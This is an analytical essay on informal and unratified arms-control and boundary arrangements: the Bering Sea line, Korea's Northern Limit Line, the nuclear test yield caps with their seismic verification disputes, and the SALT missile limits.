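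In January 2020 Russia seemed ready to leave the agreement. Konstantin Kosachev, who chaired the foreign relations committee in the upper house of parliament, met officials from the foreign ministry, the security service and the fisheries agency, and said they all wanted the government to stop recognising it. A foreign ministry spokesperson was receptive the next day. Russia did not follow through, and the U.S. Department of State still described the agreement as provisionally applied in December 2023, almost two years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

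When the United States published the outer limits of its Arctic continental shelf in 2023, it placed the last of 674 fixed points on the 1990 boundary. According to the Wilson Center's *Five Takeaways from the US Continental Shelf Announcement*, Russia's shelf limits are also consistent with the boundary, so the two countries have nothing left to negotiate there. Baumert's *The Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles* lists the line, along with the US boundaries with Cuba and Mexico, as "already negotiated". Baumert is a State Department lawyer but was writing in a personal capacity.

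In July 2026 Russia told the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, that it did not recognise the American shelf claims in the Arctic and Bering Sea. Xinhua's *Russia rejects U.S. unilateral expansion of continental shelf boundaries* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the United States setting the outer limits without following the Convention's procedures. The dispute is about how far the American shelf extends from the coast, and Russia could pursue it without reopening the 1990 line.

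Russia may have stayed in the agreement partly because of what it would lose by leaving. Article 3 makes each country's rights in the special areas depend on the agreement, so if Russia left, it could reclaim rights in the eastern areas but would lose its basis for regulating the western one. The United States could also return to its great-circle version of the 1867 line. Russia would then have to police a boundary that the US Coast Guard did not accept, and some Russian analysts doubted in 2020 that its navy was strong enough to do so.

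### The line the UN Command drew

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 set a boundary on land but none at sea. The land boundary has 1,292 markers, 200 metres apart, between the mouth of the Imjin River and the east coast, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *As North Korea hardens the DMZ, new border works near Yeoncheon* (2026). The armistice also allowed civilian shipping by both sides in the Han River estuary. In the Yellow Sea, it left the UN Command, the American-led force that had fought for the South, five groups of islands, some within sight of the North Korean coast. Each navy was to respect the waters "contiguous" to land the other side held.

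The armistice did not give a width for those waters. The UN Command favoured three nautical miles, while North Korea favoured twelve, which would have put the islands inside North Korean waters.

The UN Command then drew the Northern Limit Line by itself, between the islands and the North Korean coast. South Korean accounts date the line to 30 August 1953, although a 1974 CIA study found no record of it from before the 1960s. The Command wanted to stop its own ships and South Korea's from sailing too far north and provoking a new fight. It did not negotiate the line with North Korea and seems not to have formally notified North Korea of it. South Korea nevertheless came to regard the line as a border that North Korea had to respect.

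North Korea did not openly challenge the line until 1973, when its boats repeatedly crossed it and its officials claimed the waters around the islands. South Korea argues that the North had accepted the line by not objecting to it for two decades. But North Korea may not have known exactly where the line was, and its small navy could have stayed away for other reasons. In 1977 North Korea declared a 200-mile economic zone.

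The two Koreas came closest to a shared text in the Basic Agreement of December 1991, which took effect in February 1992. It set the line of non-aggression along the armistice's land line and the areas each side had administered until then. A protocol of September 1992 applied the same formula to the sea and committed them to keep discussing a maritime line. Neither document mentioned the Northern Limit Line. South Korea could argue that it had administered everything up to the Northern Limit Line, so the North had agreed to respect that line. North Korea could answer that the two sides would not have needed further talks if they already had a boundary.

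### Clashes over the line

In June 1999, during the crab season, North Korean patrol boats crossed the Northern Limit Line with fishing vessels. South Korean ships rammed the patrol boats to push them back, the two sides opened fire on 15 June, and a North Korean boat sank. That September North Korea announced its own military demarcation line, well south of the Northern Limit Line, which put the islands on its side. In 2000 it announced narrow channels for ships to reach the islands.

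In June 2002 a North Korean vessel fired on a South Korean patrol boat, killing six sailors. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean corvette *Cheonan* near Baengnyeong, the westernmost island, and killed 46. Investigators led by South Korea blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility. The sinking is weaker evidence about the line than the gun battles, because even if North Korea was responsible, its motive is unclear.

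The shelling of Yeonpyeong island in November 2010 is more directly connected to the Northern Limit Line. South Korean marines had been firing artillery into waters south of the line, which they considered their own. Under the North's 1999 line, those waters were North Korean. North Korea bombarded the island and killed two marines and two civilians. Under its own side's line, each army could describe its firing as lawful and the other's as an attack.

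### The 2018 agreement and its collapse

In September 2018 the North and South Korean militaries agreed to stop live firing and naval exercises in a large part of the Yellow Sea. They defined the area by islands, from Deokjeok in the south to Cho in the north. Like the buffer zones in Ladakh, this let them agree on conduct without agreeing on a border. They also promised a peace zone around the Northern Limit Line, which the agreement mentioned by name. Moon Jae-in, South Korea's president, took this as North Korean recognition of the line. The two sides never agreed on where the peace zone would be.

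South Korea had held artillery drills on the islands three or four times a year but stopped after the agreement, according to Yonhap's *韓国軍 黄海の海上境界線近くで射撃訓練* (2026). The two navies fought no battle while the agreement was in operation, but they had fought none for several years before it either, so this is only modest evidence that the agreement worked.

The agreement began to collapse in November 2023. South Korea suspended part of it after the North launched a spy satellite, and North Korea abandoned the rest. At the end of December, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, called the two Koreas hostile states. In January 2024 his forces fired about 200 shells into the sea near the islands, and he declared he would not tolerate the Northern Limit Line. South Korea suspended the whole agreement that June, after North Korea sent balloons carrying rubbish across the border.

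South Korea then resumed the island drills. It held four in 2025 and fired about 190 rounds in the first drill of 2026, on 26 February. Days earlier, at a party congress, Kim had warned the South against drills near the boundary.

In November 2026 a South Korean newspaper reported the first sighting of a North Korean ship marked "coast guard", just north of the line. It seemed to carry a 76-millimetre gun and to be watching Chinese fishing boats, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea monitoring troop activities after N. Korean vessel marked 'coast guard'* (2026). Eurasia Review's *North Korea’s Emerging Coast Guard* (2026) argues that regular inspections and fishing patrols could turn North Korea's claims into daily administration. This forecast rests on one sighting, and nobody outside North Korea has confirmed the new force's powers. But if its ships began checking fishing permits south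 of the line, South Korea would have to confront them or let North Korea build a record of control.

### The two lines compared

Neither the Bering Sea line nor the Northern Limit Line rests on a ratified treaty, but the Bering Sea has been far calmer, probably in part because American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the line there. They drew it together and published its coordinates, so even Russian politicians who call it unfair know exactly where it runs. The UN Command drew the Northern Limit Line alone, and although both Korean navies now know where it is, North Korea has never agreed to stay behind it.

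The comparison exaggerates the value of negotiation, though. The two Koreas are still formally at war, and their guns are within range of each other across a narrow sea with valuable crab grounds, whereas the Bering boundary mostly crosses remote water. Even a jointly drawn line might have failed off Korea, as the land line suggests. Both sides accepted that line in 1953, but satellite images from the summer of 2026 appear to show a North Korean military road crossing it by up to 57 metres. The company that analysed the images warned of a margin of error, but both sides at least recognise the same line on land.

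The lines also differ in how a state could abandon them. To leave the 1990 arrangement, Russia would have to notify Washington and decide which boundary it now claimed, and the United States would have a chance to respond before any trawler moved. North Korea has no such arrangement to end, so when one of its boats crosses the Northern Limit Line, the South Korean crew that meets it has to judge on the spot whether the boat has strayed or is testing them.

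## Nuclear test limits: 150 kilotons and zero

It is harder to tell whether an underground nuclear test has exceeded a limit than whether a patrol boat has crossed the Northern Limit Line. During the Cold War the United States had no instruments at Soviet test sites, so it estimated the size of each explosion from tremors recorded thousands of kilometres away. For more than 14 years the two governments observed an unratified cap of 150 kilotons, agreeing on the number but not on how to convert tremors into kilotons. The later treaty banning all nuclear explosions has a different problem, because it does not define a nuclear explosion.

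### How the number was chosen

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), they wanted something to show for the summit after the agreement they had hoped for on long-range weapons proved out of reach. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended a cap of 75 kilotons, but Nixon proposed 100. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because he had learned overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower.

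Seismologists could have monitored any of the three caps from abroad. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was chosen mainly because it interfered least with American weapons work. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large explosions in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas, whereas the Soviet Union had a remote site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. So the limit reflected what Washington was willing to give up, and nobody had to show that a 160-kiloton warhead was more dangerous than a 140-kiloton one.

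The cap applied only to tests after 31 March 1976, which gave the negotiators time to finish the companion treaty on peaceful explosions. Before then, the United States tested prototypes with two to seven times the permitted yield, and American officials assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied the data for the warheads of two new missiles. The rush of testing weakened the cap as a restraint on weapons but probably made it easier to keep, since neither side urgently needed a large test once the cap took effect.

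In Washington, both supporters and opponents of a complete test ban found reasons not to ratify. President Carter feared that senators would attach conditions to the 150-kiloton treaty that would block the complete ban he wanted. President Reagan opposed further limits and feared that ratification would lead to them. Testing continued, with about 220 American and 278 Soviet underground explosions between the date the cap took effect and the treaty's ratification. The cap did not reduce the number of tests or prevent new warhead designs, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress.

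### The allowance for small breaches

Weapons designers can't predict exactly how powerful a new device will be. A test planned at 145 kilotons might release 155. The two governments therefore recorded an understanding, which the White House sent to the Senate with the treaty in 1976. Van der Vink and Paine write that it allowed for "one or two slight, unintentional breaches per year" and that people commonly called it the "whoops" clause. A breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about it.

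This understanding is a model tolerance clause, a rule that small or unintended excesses do not count as violations. Without it, a cautious designer would have had to aim well below 150 kilotons, and a single miscalculation could have given opponents grounds to abandon the treaty. The annual limit on breaches kept a government from passing off a programme of 160-kiloton tests as accidents. However, the understanding did not say how large a "slight" breach could be, and outsiders could not observe intent. Consultations partly remedied this by letting the other side ask for an explanation.

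The clause covered mistakes by the state that carried out the test, but not by the state that measured it. The main dispute of the following decade was about the second kind of mistake. If the Soviet Union had exploded a device of exactly 150 kilotons and American seismologists had estimated 250, the United States would have seen a large breach, but the Soviet government would have had no accident to explain.

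### Turning tremors into kilotons

Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. They first calculate the explosion's magnitude, usually from P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. At each station, they divide the height of the wave by its period (the time it takes to complete one cycle), take the base-10 logarithm and add a correction for distance. The magnitude is the average over many stations. An increase of one unit means ground motion ten times as large.

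They then convert magnitude into yield with an equation of this form:

m = a + b log Y

Here *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at the site, and *b* is the rise in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield. Both depend on local rock and testing practice. The value of *b* is usually below one because testers bury larger devices deeper, where less of the energy passes into seismic waves.

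Seismologists find *a* and *b* by recording explosions of known yield. The United States mostly used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P-wave energy. The main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well. The same device therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

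The effect on yield estimates is large. For Semipalatinsk, the National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002) gives *a* as 4.45 and *b* as 0.75. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a 150-kiloton test there has a magnitude of

4.45 + (0.75 × 2.176) = 6.082

Commonly cited values for Nevada are 3.92 and 0.81, which give the same device a magnitude of only 5.68. An analyst who reads the Soviet signal with the Nevada values will calculate

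log Y = (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669

and conclude that the yield was about 470 kilotons, more than three times the true figure.

The US government kept its own coefficients secret, so this example shows how the error arises and does not reproduce any official estimate. Lg waves, a separate type that travels through the Earth's crust and largely avoids the hot rock below, support the Nevada values. The Office of Technology Assessment printed a formula that gives a 150-kiloton Nevada test an Lg magnitude of 6.00. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* reports that P-wave magnitudes in Nevada are 0.31 lower than Lg magnitudes. That implies a P-wave magnitude of 5.69, almost exactly what the commonly cited values predict.

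Seismologists call the difference between the two sites the bias, and usually put it at about 0.35 magnitude units. They correct for it by subtracting it from a Soviet magnitude before using a Nevada formula. The United States had evidence of the problem long before the treaty: in 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

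### The charge that the Soviet Union was cheating

Soon after the cap took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet Union rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for bias. But it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate Soviet tests.

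Correcting for only half the bias still leaves a serious error. If 0.175 magnitude units of bias remain and magnitude rises with yield as it does at Semipalatinsk, a 150-kiloton test appears to be about 260 kilotons. The panel's caution made it less likely that a real violation would go unnoticed, but a legal test near the limit could look like a violation. A deliberately high estimate can therefore be useful as a warning, but it is poor evidence of a violation.

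The US government used it as evidence anyway. In March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of legal obligations under the treaty. His administration had made similar charges before. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh 1987) attributed the high estimates and the "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" to a failure to account properly for the differences between the sites. Evernden worked at the US Geological Survey and Marsh at Argonne National Laboratory, both government institutions.

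The treaty could have helped settle the matter, because once it was in force each side was to give the other geological information and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area. American seismologists could then have worked out coefficients for the Soviet sites. But some senators withheld consent because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, and the data that would have improved the measurements were due only after ratification. The two governments therefore observed the cap without much of the agreed method for determining whether a test exceeded it.

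### The opponents' case

The treaty's opponents had an argument that did not depend on the size of the bias. Signals from tests at the same site are distorted in much the same way, so analysts can compare the tests even if they cannot measure any of them exactly. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation pointed out that Soviet tests at the Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site, had roughly doubled in power after 1978. If the earlier tests were near 150 kilotons, the later ones were near 300. For the later ones to be legal, the Soviet Union must have tested at less than half the limit for almost three years, which the foundation found impossible to believe.

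The foundation also complained that the treaty did not forbid concealment, so the Soviet Union could lawfully explode a device in a large cavity to muffle the signal, or report false yields in the data exchange. The cap also restricted American weapons work. By 1978 the United States had needed nuclear tests to repair faults in about a dozen types of case, and the cap ruled out any repair that required a test above 150 kilotons. It also forced the United States to choose older designs for two new missile warheads, because those had already been tested at full power.

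The Office of Technology Assessment offered other explanations for the increase after 1978. Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. These explanations made it less surprising that the early tests had been well below the cap, though they did not prove compliance. The office also thought a government that had been cheating would not have offered to let Americans calibrate its test site, because better coefficients would expose its past tests as well as future ones.

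Yield estimates for the largest tests were stronger evidence. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and colleagues corrected for a bias of 0.35 and calculated yields for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. The estimates from P waves alone ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons. When they also used surface waves where available, the highest estimate fell to 161 kilotons and the average was just under 150. One would expect these results if the Soviet Union had moved from small tests to tests at the limit.

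The opponents had a better case about the data exchange. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that many experts doubted the value of Soviet yield figures that nobody could check independently. The solution was for each country to measure an explosion at the other's site.

### How much error a cap can tolerate

In the 1980s US officials described their yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. This means that if seismologists estimate a yield of 150 kilotons, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true yield is between 75 and 300 kilotons. Smaller errors are more likely than larger ones, and more than half of all measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 118 and 190 kilotons.

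In 1987 a Defense Department official told two Senate committees that, with 95 per cent probability, a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called such statements misleading. If the errors are random, the chance that a 300-kiloton test will register as 150 or less is below 1 in 40. The chance that two such tests will both register that low is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000. The error could also make a 300-kiloton test register as 450.

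This reassurance applies only to random error, which varies unpredictably from test to test. Bias recurs in every test. If the United States had overcorrected for bias, it would have underestimated the yield of every Soviet test, and a Soviet government that knew this could have exceeded the cap repeatedly. The panel's half-correction guarded against that danger but led to false accusations.

Seismologists could reduce random error by combining yield estimates from P waves, surface waves and Lg waves, whose random errors are largely independent. If each of *n* methods has an error factor of K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√n. If each method has a factor of two, combining two methods reduces it to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. Averaging does not remove bias, so seismologists also needed to calibrate the Soviet site with explosions of known yield.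 The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that they could reach a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 without calibration and 1.3 with it.

The office found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with compliance. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the correction used, but the same method put about as many American tests above the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error alone will put about half of the estimates above the limit. The Soviet estimates were within the scatter expected from tests of 150 kilotons or less.

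The dispute was also about how accurate measurements had to be. In 1974 the US government had accepted a factor of two, or about 2.5 by today's stricter statistical convention. By the late 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for its favoured new measuring system, CORRTEX. The office noted that many people thought the administration had simply taken its standard from CORRTEX.

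Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Both had a stake, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group that had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban. He wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues because they hoped to slow the move towards further restrictions.

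### The Joint Verification Experiment

To use CORRTEX, a team drills a second hole about ten metres from the one holding the nuclear device and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable. Instruments on the surface record how quickly the intact length shrinks over a few thousandths of a second. A more powerful explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the team can estimate the yield if it knows the properties of the rock. Seismologists call this a hydrodynamic method because the rock briefly behaves like a fluid.

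Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the centre of the explosion changes the method's estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method requires foreign staff at the test site and advance notice of the test, so it cannot detect a secret explosion.

The two countries tried this in 1988, when Soviet scientists measured an American test called Kearsarge in Nevada on 17 August and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The governments had agreed that both yields would be between 100 and 150 kilotons. They did not publish the results, but if both tests stayed in that range, the seismic signals confirmed a bias of about 0.35, according to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*. The long-range estimates that seismologists had been defending were essentially correct.

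The Nevada test also showed why a reading above the limit does not prove a breach. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons. US officials insisted that it was below the threshold, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers had measured 140. These differences were well within CORRTEX's claimed accuracy. The United States was now asking for the same allowance for measurement error that its critics had wanted it to give the Soviet Union.

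The experiment removed most of the uncertainty about bias but not the random scatter in individual measurements. In February 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration stopped alleging a "likely" violation, but still said that past evidence suggested some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to make hydrodynamic measurements of tests of 50 kilotons or more and to record them at three seismic stations in the other's territory. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so every Soviet test under the cap took place while the treaty was unratified.

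### A ban that does not define an explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its first article forbids any "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", including peaceful ones. American negotiators had decided early on that a technical definition of these terms was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. A detailed definition might have shown weapons laboratories which experiments fell just outside it.

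Very small experiments are difficult to classify. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use conventional explosives to compress plutonium, but too few neutrons cause further fissions to sustain a chain reaction. In a hydronuclear experiment, the material briefly becomes supercritical, meaning each generation of fissions is larger than the last, but the reaction stops after releasing very little energy. It may release less than the conventional explosives do. Physicists can describe the difference precisely, but the word "explosion" is too vague to determine which experiments count as one.

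Until 1995 several nuclear-armed states wanted to allow some of these small tests. By later accounts, the United States favoured a limit equal to about 2 kilograms of TNT, Britain tens of kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France as much as a few hundred tons. Each limit reflected what that country's laboratories thought they needed. All of them would have been far too low for distant seismometers to check, and states without nuclear weapons objected to a ban with exceptions for those that had them.

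In August 1995 France and the United States announced that they would support a ban with no permitted yield. JASON, a group of independent scientists, had just advised the US government that very small tests would add little to its confidence in existing warheads. Britain and Russia accepted the same position in the following months. Under the resulting zero-yield understanding, as the United States interprets it, states may not carry out any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, but may carry out subcritical experiments.

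Zero was easier to agree on than 2 kilograms or 10 tons because it favoured no country's laboratory and left no higher number to bargain over. It also stood out, like Schelling's "no gas". The name "zero" is slightly misleading because even a subcritical experiment releases a tiny amount of energy from fission. The rule depends on whether a chain reaction sustains itself, but the treaty's text does not make that distinction.

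American critics have long argued that this omission allows Russia and China to conduct small tests that the United States forgoes. Defenders reply that the negotiating record and later official statements leave little doubt about what the nuclear powers accepted. The defenders have the better argument about what the ban means, but their evidence doesn't show whether every laboratory obeys it. The treaty also has no equivalent of the 1974 allowance for slight breaches, so the parties have no agreed way to treat an experiment that accidentally becomes supercritical.

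### What monitors can and cannot detect

The treaty's organisation in Vienna monitors for nuclear explosions with a network planned to have more than 300 stations. Its designers wanted it to detect explosions of about one kiloton. The National Academy of Sciences found in 2002 that the main seismic network, once complete, would detect explosions as small as 30 to 60 tons in hard rock across most of Europe, Asia and North Africa, if nobody tried to hide them.

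A tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The cavity spreads the pressure over a wider area of rock, which can reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies. At high frequencies the signal falls by a factor of only about 7 to 10, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, so stations close to the site have a better chance of detecting the test.

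An explosion of 30 tons is 15,000 times as powerful as one of 2 kilograms, so even without concealment, a state could violate the zero-yield rule many times over without producing a signal that foreign seismologists could recognise. For example, India announced two tests of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998, but outsiders could not confirm them. Stations that had recorded a large signal from India's test two days earlier detected nothing. The National Academy of Sciences calculated that any signals must have been at least 500 times smaller than those of the earlier test.

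When the network detects something suspicious, its data centre helps governments analyse the event, but each government decides for itself whether it was a nuclear explosion. The treaty provides for inspections of up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspected test, but no state can demand one until the treaty enters into force.

### Moratoria in place of a treaty

The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 named states that had nuclear reactors when the text was negotiated ratify it, so any one of them can block it indefinitely. Nine ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

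National moratoria have restrained nuclear testing by the major powers since the 1990s. An earlier moratorium failed because it was one-sided. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined, but the Reagan administration refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The next halt in testing spread to other countries. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium in October 1991, France stopped testing in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium that September. None of these governments had yet given up testing for good. In February 1992, President Boris Yeltsin ordered officials to prepare two to four tests in case the moratorium ended, and the US law allowed up to 15 more tests before the end of 1996. President Clinton extended the US moratorium instead, and the last US test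 took place in September 1992.

France broke its moratorium with six tests in 1995 and 1996, then stopped for good, and China conducted its last acknowledged test in July 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then declared moratoria. North Korea has tested six times, most recently in September 2017. The moratoria have lasted despite tests by other countries, the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 and periods of severe hostility between Washington and Moscow. It probably helped that the United States had less need for new tests, since it already had data from more than 1,000, and that any return to testing would also free its rivals to test.

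The moratoria are even less clearly defined than the treaty, since a state that announces it will not test does not have to say whether hydronuclear experiments count as tests. Lawyers could also argue about whether an experiment with a yield of a few kilograms would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

### Accusations about very small tests

In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing its moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. The agency went further in June and asserted that Russia had conducted tests that produced nuclear yield. Russia denied it. In 2020 the State Department repeated the charge in its annual report on arms control compliance. The department was more cautious about China, citing activity at the Lop Nur test site and a lack of openness as reasons for concern.

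The government did not publish the evidence behind these claims, so they are harder to assess than the accusations of the 1980s, when independent seismologists could examine the same signals and find the error. The claims may be true, since a state could hide experiments of this size from seismometers. The lack of detections by the monitoring network therefore does not support either side.

In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the treaty. Russian officials said this matched the position of the United States, which had signed but never ratified. They said Russia would remain a signatory, keep its monitoring stations running and not test unless the United States did. The withdrawal changed little in law because the treaty was not in force, but it removed one of the ratifications needed for entry into force and tied Russian restraint more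 openly to American conduct.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions or flights of missiles without warheads. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any explosive test, said three days later that the planned tests were "noncritical" and would not involve nuclear explosions. But in an interview broadcast the same day, Trump claimed that Russia and China were testing secretly and said the United States would test too. Putin then ordered his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests.

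The American charges became more specific in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He accused China of muffling explosions to avoid detection. Another official later said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 near Lop Nur. China rejected the accusation. The treaty's organisation reported two very small events 12 seconds apart but could not determine their cause.

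Published formulas that convert seismic magnitude into yield allow a rough check of the accusation. The National Academy of Sciences calculated that a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to between 5 and 22 tons in hard rock if the tester does not muffle the explosion. For the yield to have been in the hundreds of tons, China would have had to reduce the signal by a factor of roughly ten or more. A large cavity could do that, so the accusation is physically plausible. But the formulas come from other sites, and the coefficients may differ at Lop Nur. They also apply only if the event was an explosion, which the seismic record alone cannot establish.

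As of late 2026, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. Russia has promised not to test as long as the United States does not. Trump has promised to test "on an equal basis", so American restraint depends on what Washington believes Russia and China are doing. If American officials believe that either country is conducting very small tests, they could use that belief to justify American tests, and the monitoring network could not show whether they were right.

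## Missile limits kept without a treaty in force: SALT and New START

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear forces in 1972, they counted launchers as a proxy for strategic capability. These were mainly tubes on submarines and silos on land, and satellites could photograph the silos. The two governments continued to observe the limits after the agreement expired in 1977, and later observed those of a treaty that never entered into force. Both kept to most of the numerical limits for years, and their worst disputes were about how to classify missiles.

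### SALT I and the undefined heavy missile

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement restricted offensive missiles for five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) describes the Interim Agreement as a holding action. Neither country could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. That left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. The United States could have up to 710 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950, but only if they dismantled older launchers. Under a without-prejudice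 clause, these unequal numbers set no precedent for the next treaty.

The delegations also agreed that, until the Interim Agreement took effect, neither side would do anything its terms would prohibit, unless one of them gave notice that it would not proceed with ratification or approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) reproduces the exchange. This standstill was stricter than the duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, because a single new silo would have broken it. It lasted until the agreement entered into force that October.

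The SS-9, the largest missile in the Soviet arsenal, worried the United States more than any other. A bigger missile can carry more or larger warheads, and American planners feared an attack on their silos. Article II barred both countries from converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy". The Americans wanted a common definition, but the Soviet delegation refused. On the day of signing, the Americans recorded their own definition, which counted as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side, the Soviet SS-11.

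The two delegations agreed that neither country would "significantly" increase the dimensions of its silos when modernising its missiles, which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15 per cent. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so widening it by 15 per cent adds 32 per cent to its volume (1.15² = 1.32). Deepening it by 15 per cent as well brings the total increase to 52 per cent (1.15³ = 1.52). The wording left unclear whether a country could do both, and it did not limit how much of the silo the missile could fill.

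In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began putting a new missile, the SS-19, into rebuilt SS-11 silos. It was much larger than the SS-11 and carried six warheads, each with its own target. It counted as a heavy missile under the American definition. The United States raised the matter in 1975 but did not call it a violation, since the Soviet Union had never accepted that definition.

Many in Washington still felt cheated. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, had told members of Congress in June 1972 that a light missile could not be replaced by one larger than the heaviest existing light missile. He was presenting the American definition as if both sides had agreed to it. The Heritage Foundation later argued in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* that purely legal defences of Soviet conduct can be self-defeating if they ignore the politics of the negotiations.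 The criticism has some force, because Soviet engineers were already developing the SS-19 in 1972 and their government had a clear reason to avoid a definition. But the Americans signed knowing that the Soviet side had refused one.

The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, before its replacement was ready. In late September, the two governments had announced in parallel statements that they would keep observing the limits while negotiations continued. As with the 150-kiloton cap the year before, they did not sign anything new. Continuing was easy because the main obligation was not to build more silos, and the agreement's expiry did not require either side to destroy anything.

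### The ceilings and definitions of SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Its numerical limits were nested, and each side could choose its own mix of weapons within them. Three of the limits concerned missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that one missile can send to different targets. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* includes the forces each government declared on the day of signing, from which one can calculate the totals below.

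| What counted | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ICBM and submarine launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRV missile launchers plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRV missile launchers | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRV ICBM launchers | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The negotiators finally defined a heavy ICBM, a question that an American paper in the Ford Library had listed as unresolved in November 1975. An ICBM was heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed by the date of signature. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. An accompanying statement identified the SS-19 as the heaviest light ICBM. The United States had obtained a definition, but one that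 classed an existing Soviet missile as light even though it was heavy by the American definition of 1972. The text did not give the SS-19's weight in kilograms, so each side had to use its own estimate when judging later missiles.

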